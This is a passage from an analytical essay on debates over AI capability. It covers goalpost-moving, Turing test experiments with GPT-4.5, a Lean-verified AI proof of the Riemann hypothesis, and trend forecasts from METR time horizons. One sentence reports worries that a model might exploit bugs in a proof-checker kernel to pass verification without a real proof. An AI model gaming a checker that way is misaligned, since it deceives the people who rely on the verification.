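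This was a reasonable change. Deep Blue could only play chess, so Hofstadter had a good reason to deny that it had general intelligence, and he wasn't denying it simply because it was a machine. He acknowledged that his premise that only general intelligence could win at chess was false. But he had learned that he could be badly wrong about what a task requires, which should have made him less confident about other tasks.

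By 2023 Hofstadter had lost that confidence. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk* reproduces an interview in which he listed "things that computers shouldn't be able to do", starting with Deep Blue's victory at chess, then Go, translation and poetry. He had always thought that machines could rival people in principle, but had expected it to take hundreds of years. He described the collapse of his core beliefs as traumatic. Chess alone can be explained as a special case, but each further surprise is harder to explain that way.

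Anyone who accuses critics of moving the goalposts should also check that the same critics held the earlier standard. For example, nobody has changed their mind if one person says in 1979 that chess requires intelligence and another says in 1997 that it doesn't.

### When it is reasonable to change a test

A teacher who finds that pupils have memorised the spelling list will test them on new words, and nobody thinks this is unfair. The list was a *proxy test*, a task that serves as a sign of a broader ability that is hard to measure directly. Three questions help to distinguish this kind of change from an excuse:

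- *Was the old test only a proxy?* If people wanted the task done for its own sake, as they want a translation, then a machine that does it has succeeded, however it did it.
- *Was the reason for rejecting the test available beforehand?* If critics produce it only after a machine has passed, they may simply dislike the result.
- *Have the critics fixed the new test in advance, and would they apply it to people?* Otherwise they can change it again, or demand something that most people can't do.

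A reason for discounting a machine's success can be good even if nobody thought of it beforehand. Researchers did not notice BERT's reliance on the word "not" until after its high score, but they then tested their suspicion by removing the clue.

In 2002, Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. They set the rules in advance, which makes it hard for either side to change what counts as passing. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must, on the whole, rank it at least as human as two of the three people.

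### GPT-4.5 and the Turing test

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen had each interrogator talk to a single partner. The best version of GPT-4 convinced interrogators that it was human 49.7 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for real people. In March 2025 they reported a much stronger result, from a version of the test closer to Turing's original game.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) put two chats side by side on an interrogator's screen, one with a person and one with a program. The interrogator typed messages to both for up to five minutes and then decided which was the human. The participants were 126 students and 158 online workers, who took turns as the interrogator and the person being questioned. If interrogators can't tell the difference, they should pick the program as the human about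 half the time.

| Program | How often interrogators chose it over the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, minimal instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 21% |

The character was an introverted young person who used slang and knew a lot about internet culture. When GPT-4.5 played this character, interrogators picked the real person as the human 27 per cent of the time. Students were harder to fool than online workers, perhaps because they could ask about campus life, but they still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in 69 per cent of games. Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations and GPT-5, and interrogators chose the model 59 per cent of the time.

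Strictly speaking, interrogators who choose the program as the human 73 per cent of the time are detecting a difference, since reversing their verdicts would usually give the right answer. Jones and Bergen reply that some people also seem more human than others. They add that the program was told to act like an introvert who uses slang, and that the same instruction might have improved the human players' results too.

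Whether a model passes also depends on the threshold. Interrogators were right in 64 per cent of the games GPT-4.5 played with minimal instructions, which would have met Turing's forecast that they would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. But it did significantly worse than the human players in the student group. Jones and Bergen wrote down their hypotheses before they collected the data, which guarded against choosing the easier threshold afterwards.

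Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of Turing test games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence.

Marcus was more dismissive in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, calling it a test of human gullibility. He had said much the same in the *New Yorker* in 2014, so he was not changing his position. Block had rejected the test as a criterion of intelligence in 1981, using an imaginary machine that stores every conversation. Someone who had accepted the test until 2025 and then decided that it only measures gullibility would be in a weaker position.

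Marcus also proposed a replacement in 2014, in which a program would watch an unfamiliar television programme and answer questions about it. In 2025 he said that the program should have no advantage over a person watching for the first time, and bet that no system then available would come close to human performance. The proposal meets most of the conditions for a fair revision, but it lacks someone to write the questions and score the answers, which he thought might cost 25 to 50 million dollars.

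He also suspected that a trained judge with several hours would do better than these interrogators. He may well be right, but in the experiments people who knew more about language models were not consistently better at spotting them. Judges can also mistake people for computers. At a Turing test contest in 1991, three judges took Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer. One thought that no human would know so much about him.

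### A proof in 17 million lines

Nobody can attribute the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to gullible judges. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. It follows that the number of primes up to n stays within roughly √n of a standard formula's estimate. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the hypothesis one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that settled another, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids.

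Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Claude had not proved the Riemann hypothesis (it "couldn't pull that off") but had made progress on a related question. Not long afterwards, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge released a four-page note instead of an ordinary paper. The proof itself consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

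Lean's *kernel*, a small program at its centre, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. People therefore have to trust the kernel, but they don't have to trust Claude or understand its ideas. Since a kernel can have bugs, they also run the proof through separately written checkers, which are unlikely to have the same bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI had helped expose several such bugs that year, and that some people worried a model might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. He had not seen a model try this without being asked. He had also just written a formally verified checker, which the Lean community used on the Riemann proof. Two independent kernels accepted the whole proof on the first day, and the community certified it as correct the next day.

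A proof checker can't establish that the theorem it has checked is the Riemann hypothesis, so someone has to read the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through it clause by clause. The line about the zeta function comes from Lean's mathematical library, and other people had already examined it closely. A mathematician therefore has to understand about twenty lines, rather than 17 million, to be confident that the hypothesis is true.

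The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think that this leaves out much of what proofs are for. Their argument is roughly:

1. A proof gives people a reason of their own to believe a theorem, so that they don't have to take anyone's word for it.
2. They get such a reason only if they can grasp the argument and discuss it with others.
3. So a proof has to be intelligible and shareable, and a mass of code that nobody can follow does not do a proof's job.

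De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes. The standard explanation of why such proofs still work is that someone could, in principle, fill in every step and produce a formal proof. On that view, a formal proof, such as one written in Lean, is the ideal, and a textbook proof approximates it. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the large number of formal proofs produced by AI may lead mathematicians to rethink this ideal.

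They are right that the code gives people certainty without understanding. Mathematicians once generally had to understand a theorem to prove it, so "proof" could stand for both certainty and understanding. But "empty triumph" goes too far. Mathematicians have published many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and the conclusions of those results are now theorems, whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true.

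The argument may also apply only for a while. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, a guide to the code, divides it into 14 components and gives the main idea in three steps:

1. Certain sums over the primes stay below a limit throughout some very long stretches of numbers, which occur arbitrarily far out.
2. A zero to the right of the line would push the sums over that limit, so there are none.
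3. The relevant zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left either.

Most of the difficulty is in the first step. On 25 November a 76,000-line version of the proof appeared, less than a two-hundredth the length of the original, and computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it too. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

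Proofs found by AI can be easy to follow. Physics World describes one from earlier in 2026 that solved, in less than a page, a Paul Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years. The magazine compares it to the "Proofs from The Book", Erdős's name for perfectly elegant arguments.

### Did mathematicians want understanding before 2026?

The editors' introduction to De Toffoli and Duede's article calls their view a "radical new definition" of proof, but parts of it are decades old. If the definition were new, it would look like a retreat, because it would have appeared just as a machine met the old standard.

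Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 by using a computer to check more cases than anyone could check by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that mathematicians must be able to survey a proof, and that nobody could survey this one. The mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that the controversy arose because people wanted to understand the proof, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with Thurston's later remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding" and not theorems by themselves.

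Philosophers had also discussed AI and proof before the recent results. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, available by early 2025, Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable.

Mathematicians, however, have not always acted as if they wanted understanding. Bessis, a former research mathematician, quotes G. H. Hardy's remark that explaining mathematics is work for "second-rate minds". Bessis says the best jobs went to the people who proved the hardest theorems, while new definitions earned nothing. His own reputation came from solving a well-known problem, although he thinks the definitions he used to solve it were the better work. The Clay Institute likewise offered its million dollars for solutions. Collas (2026) concludes that AI exposed, rather than created, the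 confusion between theorems and understanding.

Mathematicians have accepted proofs that nobody could fully check by hand. Riehl, in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, recalls that in 1998 Thomas Hales announced a computer-assisted proof of Kepler's conjecture about packing spheres. After four years, 12 referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but couldn't check all the calculations. A leading journal published it in 2005.

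Thurston and others had said long before that mathematics is for understanding, and famous problems were partly a proxy for that, so holding this view now is not a retreat. A minority had also claimed that an unreadable proof is not a *proof*, but people who make that claim now after accepting the Kepler proof would need to explain what is different. Anyone who predicted that a machine would never settle a problem like this was wrong about what machines could do.

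If understanding is the goal, critics should say how they would test for it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Fortune (2026) that to understand a result is to "make it fit in your brain", so that you could regenerate it from the idea. A test could give mathematicians an explanation of a proof, take it away, and ask them to reconstruct the argument or use the idea on a new problem. This would work equally well for explanations by people and by models. But Boston Review notes that philosophers have recently given several incompatible accounts of mathematical understanding, so not everyone would accept the test.

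Noam Brown of OpenAI proposed a different standard in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. He said mathematics isn't solved, because his company's model Astra isn't building new branches of it. Brown states clearly what is missing, and he has no incentive to play down the achievement. But few mathematicians have founded a branch of mathematics, so a machine that can't may still have every ability an ordinary mathematician has.

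### Names that promise too much

AI researchers have often named programs after abilities the programs had not been shown to have. In a 1976 article, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Drew McDermott called such names *wishful mnemonics*. If a programmer calls part of a program UNDERSTAND, both readers and the programmer may believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it implemented part of understanding. He also criticized the name of the General Problem Solver, a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, because he thought it had caused a lot of needless excitement. He proposed renaming the program the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

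McDermott's exercise is still useful. Whether a "reasoning model" really reasons, for example, depends on what its written working does, not on its name. The exercise works just as well for unflattering names. Someone who calls a model a parrot should be able to make the same case when the model is called G0034 instead.

People also read too much into what programs write. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. The program looked for keywords and turned the user's statements into questions. If someone typed that they were unhappy, it might ask whether coming here would help them feel less unhappy. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He was shocked at how quickly such a simple program could delude normal people. The tendency to see human understanding in a program's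 output is now called the *ELIZA effect*. The Oxford philosopher Peter Millican told Communications of the ACM that the ease of deceiving people somewhat undermines the Turing test.

Many interrogators who judged ELIZA to be human in Jones and Bergen's experiment did so because it didn't match their idea of an AI, so the ELIZA effect doesn't explain all the votes it got. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." These interrogators had got used to polite language models and took ELIZA's clumsy replies as a sign that it was human.

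A well-known case of lowering the standard came in 2014, when the organisers of a London contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It had convinced a third of the judges that it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, a persona that excused its bad English and ignorance. The organisers had treated Turing's forecast about the year 2000 as a pass mark. Marcus tried the program and found that it mostly changed the subject or made jokes.

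### Has AI already reached general intelligence?

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, who work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and computer science. They answered yes, using a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. They argued that this requires neither perfection nor mastery of every field, since no person has either, and that it doesn't require a humanlike way of working.

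Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes how they sorted the evidence into tiers:

| Tier | What it includes | Met in February 2026, according to Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
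| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not required, since few people manage it |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nine months later, arguably belongs in the superhuman tier.

Chen and colleagues also criticized those who say that models only recombine their training data. These critics expect models to fail at truly new problems, and when a model solves one, they expect failure on problems that are slightly more novel. Chen and colleagues objected that a hypothesis that is scaled back each time a model succeeds is not a good scientific theory. This is a fair complaint about anyone who keeps postponing the predicted failure, but it doesn't apply to critics who correctly predicted failure on particular tasks, or to those like Searle, who never predicted failure.

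Some critics replied that Chen and colleagues had moved the goalposts themselves. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story pointed out that their definition of general intelligence refers to the tasks people can do. But in response to the objection that models have no bodies, they called requiring physical skills an "anthropocentric bias". They argued that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent, and that Stephen Hawking's disability did not diminish his intelligence. Story answered that the alien might be intelligent without meeting their definition of *general* intelligence.

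They could reply that controlling one's limbs isn't a cognitive task, but then they would need to say which tasks are cognitive before looking at what models can do. Setting goals raises a similar problem. They conceded that models did not form goals independently but argued that an oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent. Will Conner objected that this barely addresses the view that general intelligence involves forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting to pursue them.

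Chen and colleagues compared models' hallucinations to people's false memories. Elisa Freschi thought the word "hallucination" made the two sound more alike than they are. If we apply McDermott's exercise and say only that models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, we leave open whether those resemble human mistakes. Another commenter suggested testing this by comparing how well people and models can tell which of their answers are likely to be wrong.

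In the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, one reader complained that Chen and colleagues chose low standards when it suited them. Because models have access to far more data, memory and energy than a person, the reader proposed comparing the two under equal limits on energy and space. Comparing them without those limits, the reader said, was like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and saying "see, we achieved flight". Efficiency is worth measuring, but nobody judges people this way or thinks a scientist less intelligent for having a large library.

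The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better objection. Chen and colleagues had argued that we infer intelligence from behaviour in other people, so we should do the same with machines. Maudlin replied that when we see a person solve a problem, we also know that they have a human brain and probably work much as we do. He compared this to shopping for fruit, where a quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know someone has been making convincing fakes.

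Maudlin's argument is more persuasive than Vannacci's claim that the known principle of language models already explains their behaviour, because it requires only that the same behaviour can be weaker evidence in one case than in another. Requiring more evidence from a machine is therefore not necessarily a double standard, but it becomes one if no evidence would be enough. Just as we can cut the apple open, we can examine a model's internal workings or give it problems unlike any in its training data. Maudlin accepts that performance alone would never convince him, so to avoid a double standard he would need to say what other evidence would.

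### Anthropocentric bias

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argued in 2024 that people who try hard not to humanise machines can make the opposite mistake, which they called *anthropocentric bias* and divided into two kinds.

They call one *auxiliary oversight*, which means blaming a model's failure on a lack of ability when something else caused it. In 2023, Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy tested models' knowledge of grammar in two ways. They asked the models directly about pairs of sentences, and they measured the probability the models assigned to each sentence. The direct questions often gave worse results, so a researcher who used only questions would have underestimated what the models had learned. Psychologists take the same care with small children, who may know more than they can explain.

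The other bias, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is dismissing a model's method because people don't use it. Hofstadter complained that Deep Blue doesn't play chess like a person. He would have shown this bias if he had concluded that Deep Blue wasn't really good at chess, but his complaint isn't an example of it as long as the question is how people play.

We can avoid this bias and still reject some methods. Millière and Rathkopf recommend combining careful tests of behaviour with studies of what happens inside the model, to find out what method it uses and how widely that method works. Claude's method of adding 36 and 59 is a way of doing arithmetic, even though schools don't teach it, and part of it also worked in contexts that didn't mention addition. BERT's shortcut was not a way of understanding arguments, because it worked only when the test contained the clue.

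## Extending a trend and predicting that it will stop

People who agree about what machines can do today may still disagree about what they will do next year. Optimists often reason like this:

1. Progress on measure M has followed a certain curve.
2. So it will stay on that curve.
3. So machines will reach goal G when the curve gets there.

Sceptics can start from the same progress and conclude the opposite:

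1. Progress so far came from the easy part of the problem, or from an input that will run out.
2. The rest is harder.
3. So progress will stall before machines reach G.

The optimists must also assume that whatever has driven progress will keep driving it, and the sceptics that nobody will find another way forward. The past record alone doesn't establish either assumption. Armstrong and colleagues quote a Boeing engineer who said that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which held ten people.

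### Forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s

Herbert Simon predicted in a 1957 talk, which he and Newell published the following year, that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and compose music that critics valued. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs by then. His main evidence was the Logic Theorist, which was about a year old. A computer at the University of Illinois had also recently composed a string quartet. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

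Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. He had seen students at MIT write programs that solved calculus problems from first-year exams and geometric analogy puzzles, and answered algebra questions written in simple English. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he denied saying it.

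Nobody had a curve to extend when making these forecasts. Each program did something no program had done before, which showed that progress was possible but not how quickly it would continue on harder problems. The Logic Theorist proved theorems that people had already proved, in a small system with a few rules, and Simon's forecasts depended on the same methods working on much larger problems. A computer did beat the world chess champion, but it took forty years from the talk instead of the predicted ten.

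### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Bar-Hillel complained in the 1960s that when AI researchers first got a computer to do something, they thought the rest only required technical skill. He held that going from not doing a task at all to doing it a little is a much smaller step than going from there to doing it well. Dreyfus similarly argued that by the researchers' standards, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. The New York Review of Books noted that his book gave many examples of small early successes leading to overconfidence.

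Dreyfus (2012) returned to the argument in *A History of First Step Fallacies* and credited Bar-Hillel with the name "first step fallacy". He explained that calling something a first step assumes that there is a successful last one. In this version, someone climbs a hill and expects to reach the sky by continuing, although they may have overlooked a serious problem ahead.

This is a good objection to Simon's inference. But Dreyfus also said that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible, and the image makes this sound better supported than it was. We know that trees end far below the moon, but nobody knew how far the methods of the 1960s, or of 2012, could go. Later in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and helped start the second revival of neural networks. Dreyfus attributed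 the excitement about superhuman AI to a wish to live for ever. That may explain why some people believed the forecasts, but it isn't evidence about whether the forecasts were right.

A better way to judge a first step is to try problems between it and the goal, and see how quickly they get harder.

### The Lighthill report

The mathematician James Lighthill gave the *combinatorial explosion*, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem gets larger, as a reason why early successes would not lead to much more. In his 1973 review of the field, commissioned by Britain's Science Research Council, he concluded that its discoveries had not had the impact researchers had promised, and he thought the combinatorial explosion was one general cause.

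If a program has b options at each step and looks d steps ahead, it faces

b × b × … × b = bᵈ

sequences. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead (five by each player) means considering about 2.8 million billion sequences. A computer a thousand times as fast could look only ln(1000)/ln(35) ≈ 1.9 moves further in the same time. Even if computers keep doubling in speed, a program that searches this way improves by only a fixed number of moves with each thousandfold gain.

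Lighthill observed that the more successful programs cut down the search by using knowledge that people had supplied about one narrow subject. He therefore expected useful work in particular applications, but not a general-purpose intelligent machine. This conclusion follows from the combinatorial explosion only if machines cannot acquire such knowledge themselves.

AlphaZero later learned which chess moves are worth considering by playing against itself. If a trained network leaves only three moves to consider at each step, there are 59,049 possible sequences of ten moves. A thousandfold increase in speed then lets the program search about six moves further ahead, compared with two when there are about 30 moves to consider at each step. The number of sequences still grows exponentially, but with a much smaller base.

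Researchers had known about the problem from the start. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there were about 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess. Lighthill was right that researchers had no general solution and that faster computers would not provide one. His argument was a good method claim about programs that search with hand-written knowledge. It was a much weaker argument for giving up on the larger goal, but his report contributed to deep cuts in British funding for AI.

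### When a curve is worth extending

Today's forecasters are in a better position than Simon was because they have years of measurements, but what they measure has to be closely tied to what they are predicting. At a conference in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously be better at reading scans within five years. Gary Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) opens with this forecast and points out that no radiologist had been replaced. Programs had become much better at finding abnormalities in images. But radiologists also perform procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis, so nobody could predict from a trend in scan-reading performance when hospitals would stop needing them.

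It also helps to know what causes a trend, because one can then check whether the causes are likely to last. Armstrong and colleagues call Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, a "non-causal model" because one can extend it without knowing its causes. Progress in language models comes partly from spending on computers, which can't keep growing forever. A company that triples its spending every year will be spending 243 times as much after five years. Progress also comes from better training methods, whose limit is harder to identify.

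Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a trend by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently, a test they call *counterfactual resiliency*. One of their examples is Robin Hanson's model, which treats changes in brain size, hunting, farming and industry as a series and uses their timing to predict the next revolution, probably AI. But a different climate could have delayed farming, and a Europe without large coal reserves might have industrialised later. The dates seem to depend on accidents, so they probably don't form a pattern that can predict anything.

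Moore's law does better on this test. Armstrong and colleagues found it hard to think of plausible events that would have broken it while technological civilisation lasted, except perhaps the absence of a free market. That exception is useful because it identifies an assumption behind the trend. But the test relies on what people can imagine, and a trend that has lasted for decades can easily look inevitable.

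The test makes recent progress in language models look less inevitable. Investors might have lost interest after a disappointing model in 2023, or a war might have stopped the supply of chips from Taiwan. Either would probably have slowed progress a lot. So anyone who extends the current trend is also predicting that investment and the supply of chips will continue.

### Exponentials and S-curves

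Growth that eventually levels off often follows an *S-curve*, which looks almost exactly like an exponential at the beginning. If E is the value on the exponential and L is the ceiling, the S-curve with the same early growth has the value

S = E / (1 + E/L)

While E is small compared with L, the denominator is close to 1 and the two curves are nearly equal. The table compares an exponential that starts at one hour and doubles every four months with an S-curve that has a ceiling of 1,000 hours.

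| Months | Exponential (hours) | S-curve (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 24 | 64 | 60 |
| 36 | 512 | 339 |
| 48 | 4,096 | 804 |

In real data, measurement errors can hide the difference. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) says its estimates of AI progress could be too high or too low by about a factor of two. With errors that large, a single measurement would not reliably distinguish the two curves even after three years.

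METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why the organisation fits an exponential. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves on models released up to March 2025, and they fitted much worse. An S-curve was a poor choice because growth had shown no sign of slowing, so tiny changes in the data would have greatly changed the estimated ceiling. There may still be a ceiling, but the data could not show where it is. Sceptics are right that every exponential ends, but they need other evidence to predict when this one will.

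### From one hour to 27

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. It pays professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In the simplest version, a model's chance p of completing a task that takes people t minutes is given by

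log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α reflects the model's ability and β reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to one half makes the left side zero, so the time horizon is 2 raised to the power α/β.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and the model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

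In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report of that November, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Going from 1 to 27 takes log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 doublings, so over 20 months the doubling time is

20 / 4.75 ≈ 4.2 months

Kinniment and colleagues give a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, one hour would have become about 47 hours in 20 months. Their figure need not conflict with the one calculated above, because a trend line uses results from many models, while that calculation uses only two points, taken from different sets of tasks.

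METR had to change the tasks because the models had become too capable for the old ones. By May 2026 it was warning that estimates above 16 hours on the old set were unreliable. But tasks that take people equally long are not always equally hard for a model. If the new tasks are hard enough to halve a model's measured horizon, 27 hours on them corresponds to 54 on the old ones, and the doubling time becomes 3.5 months. If they are easy enough to double it, 27 hours corresponds to 13.5, and the doubling time becomes 5.3 months.

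Other errors matter less, because they affect all the estimates equally. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. That doesn't affect the doubling time, since growing from 2.3 hours to 62 takes as many doublings as growing from one hour to 27. Doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. The exception might be an error that grows with the length of the task, for example if METR recruited better programmers for harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

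Some errors have affected the estimates for recent models more than those for older ones. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its horizon estimates by up to 20 per cent for recent models and by less for earlier ones. Taking 20 per cent off only the 27-hour horizon would lengthen the doubling time from 4.2 months to 4.5.

A doubling may also represent more progress in one part of the scale than in another. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for models as tasks taking 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the growth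 has been exponential.

### A year ahead

Even people who agree that growth is exponential can make very different forecasts. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, after a year it will be

27 × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 270 hours

which is nearly seven working weeks. If it doubles every 7 months, it will be

27 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 90 hours

or a little over two. Seven months is roughly the average since 2019. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. A forecaster has to decide whether to use the long-run average or the recent rate, or to expect the doubling time to go on shrinking.

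Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, faced this choice in January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but she raised her median forecast to 24 because growth seemed to have sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) judged this forecast much too conservative because a model released in February had already reached an estimated 12 hours. That single result was a poor reason to abandon a forecast based on many, since its range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure of 27 hours turned out to be close to her original median, although the harder tasks make the comparison uncertain.

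Her latest extrapolation is more dramatic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI already seems to have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, and that a "naive extrapolation" in which such acceleration compounds leads to superintelligence within a year. A simple example shows why compounding matters so much. Suppose that progress takes six months to double in speed, and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time for all future doublings is then

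6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

If each doubling takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, the total is 60 months, and if they all take equally long, the total has no limit. The forecast therefore depends heavily on this ratio, which nobody can yet measure well and which could change if experiments, chips or human decisions become the bottleneck.

### Real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much real work. Horizons also vary between fields. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

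In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such curves with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. Scores on other benchmarks implied that in September the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent success. Naam says that length is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 177 times Google's, which makes those figures about 12 and 9 minutes.

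This is a serious problem for anyone who reads a time horizon as the length of job a company can hand over, but a smaller one for the trend. If horizons for real work grew just as fast from a lower starting point, they would be about seven doublings behind, or roughly two years at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam argues that they are also growing much more slowly, but his evidence covers only June to October. He also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would lower the horizon without showing that the models were weak.

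Other evidence also points to a gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Three predicted walls

Marcus's 2022 essay was about *scaling laws*, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as developers use more computation, data and parameters. In a passage that Fortune (2025) reprinted, he called these laws "mere observations" that might not hold forever. He also denied that predicting words better amounted to the deep comprehension that true AI would need. He expected the benefits of scaling to run out, rather than the supply of text or chips.

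A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which relied largely on the same methods at a larger scale and was much better at a wide range of tasks. If the title meant that progress was about to stall, it was wrong. Marcus has since described the essay more narrowly, telling *Communications of the ACM* that it was about why scaling would not lead to general intelligence. In his own review, *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he granted that scaling had "undeniably helped" but said that it had not solved the problems he had named. Both claims were already in the original essay, but GPT-4 is a less direct test of either one than of the title.

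In November 2024 several news organisations reported that OpenAI's next large model was a smaller improvement than the company had hoped, and that its competitors were having similar trouble. The next month Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would end in its current form because there is only one internet. This time people had identified a specific input that would run out, human-written text. Marcus saw these developments as support for his essay.

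By then OpenAI had released the reasoning model o1, which relied on reinforcement learning using problems with checkable answers and so needed much less new human writing. Epoch AI later found that several measures of AI progress had clearly sped up around the time such models appeared, though it warned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

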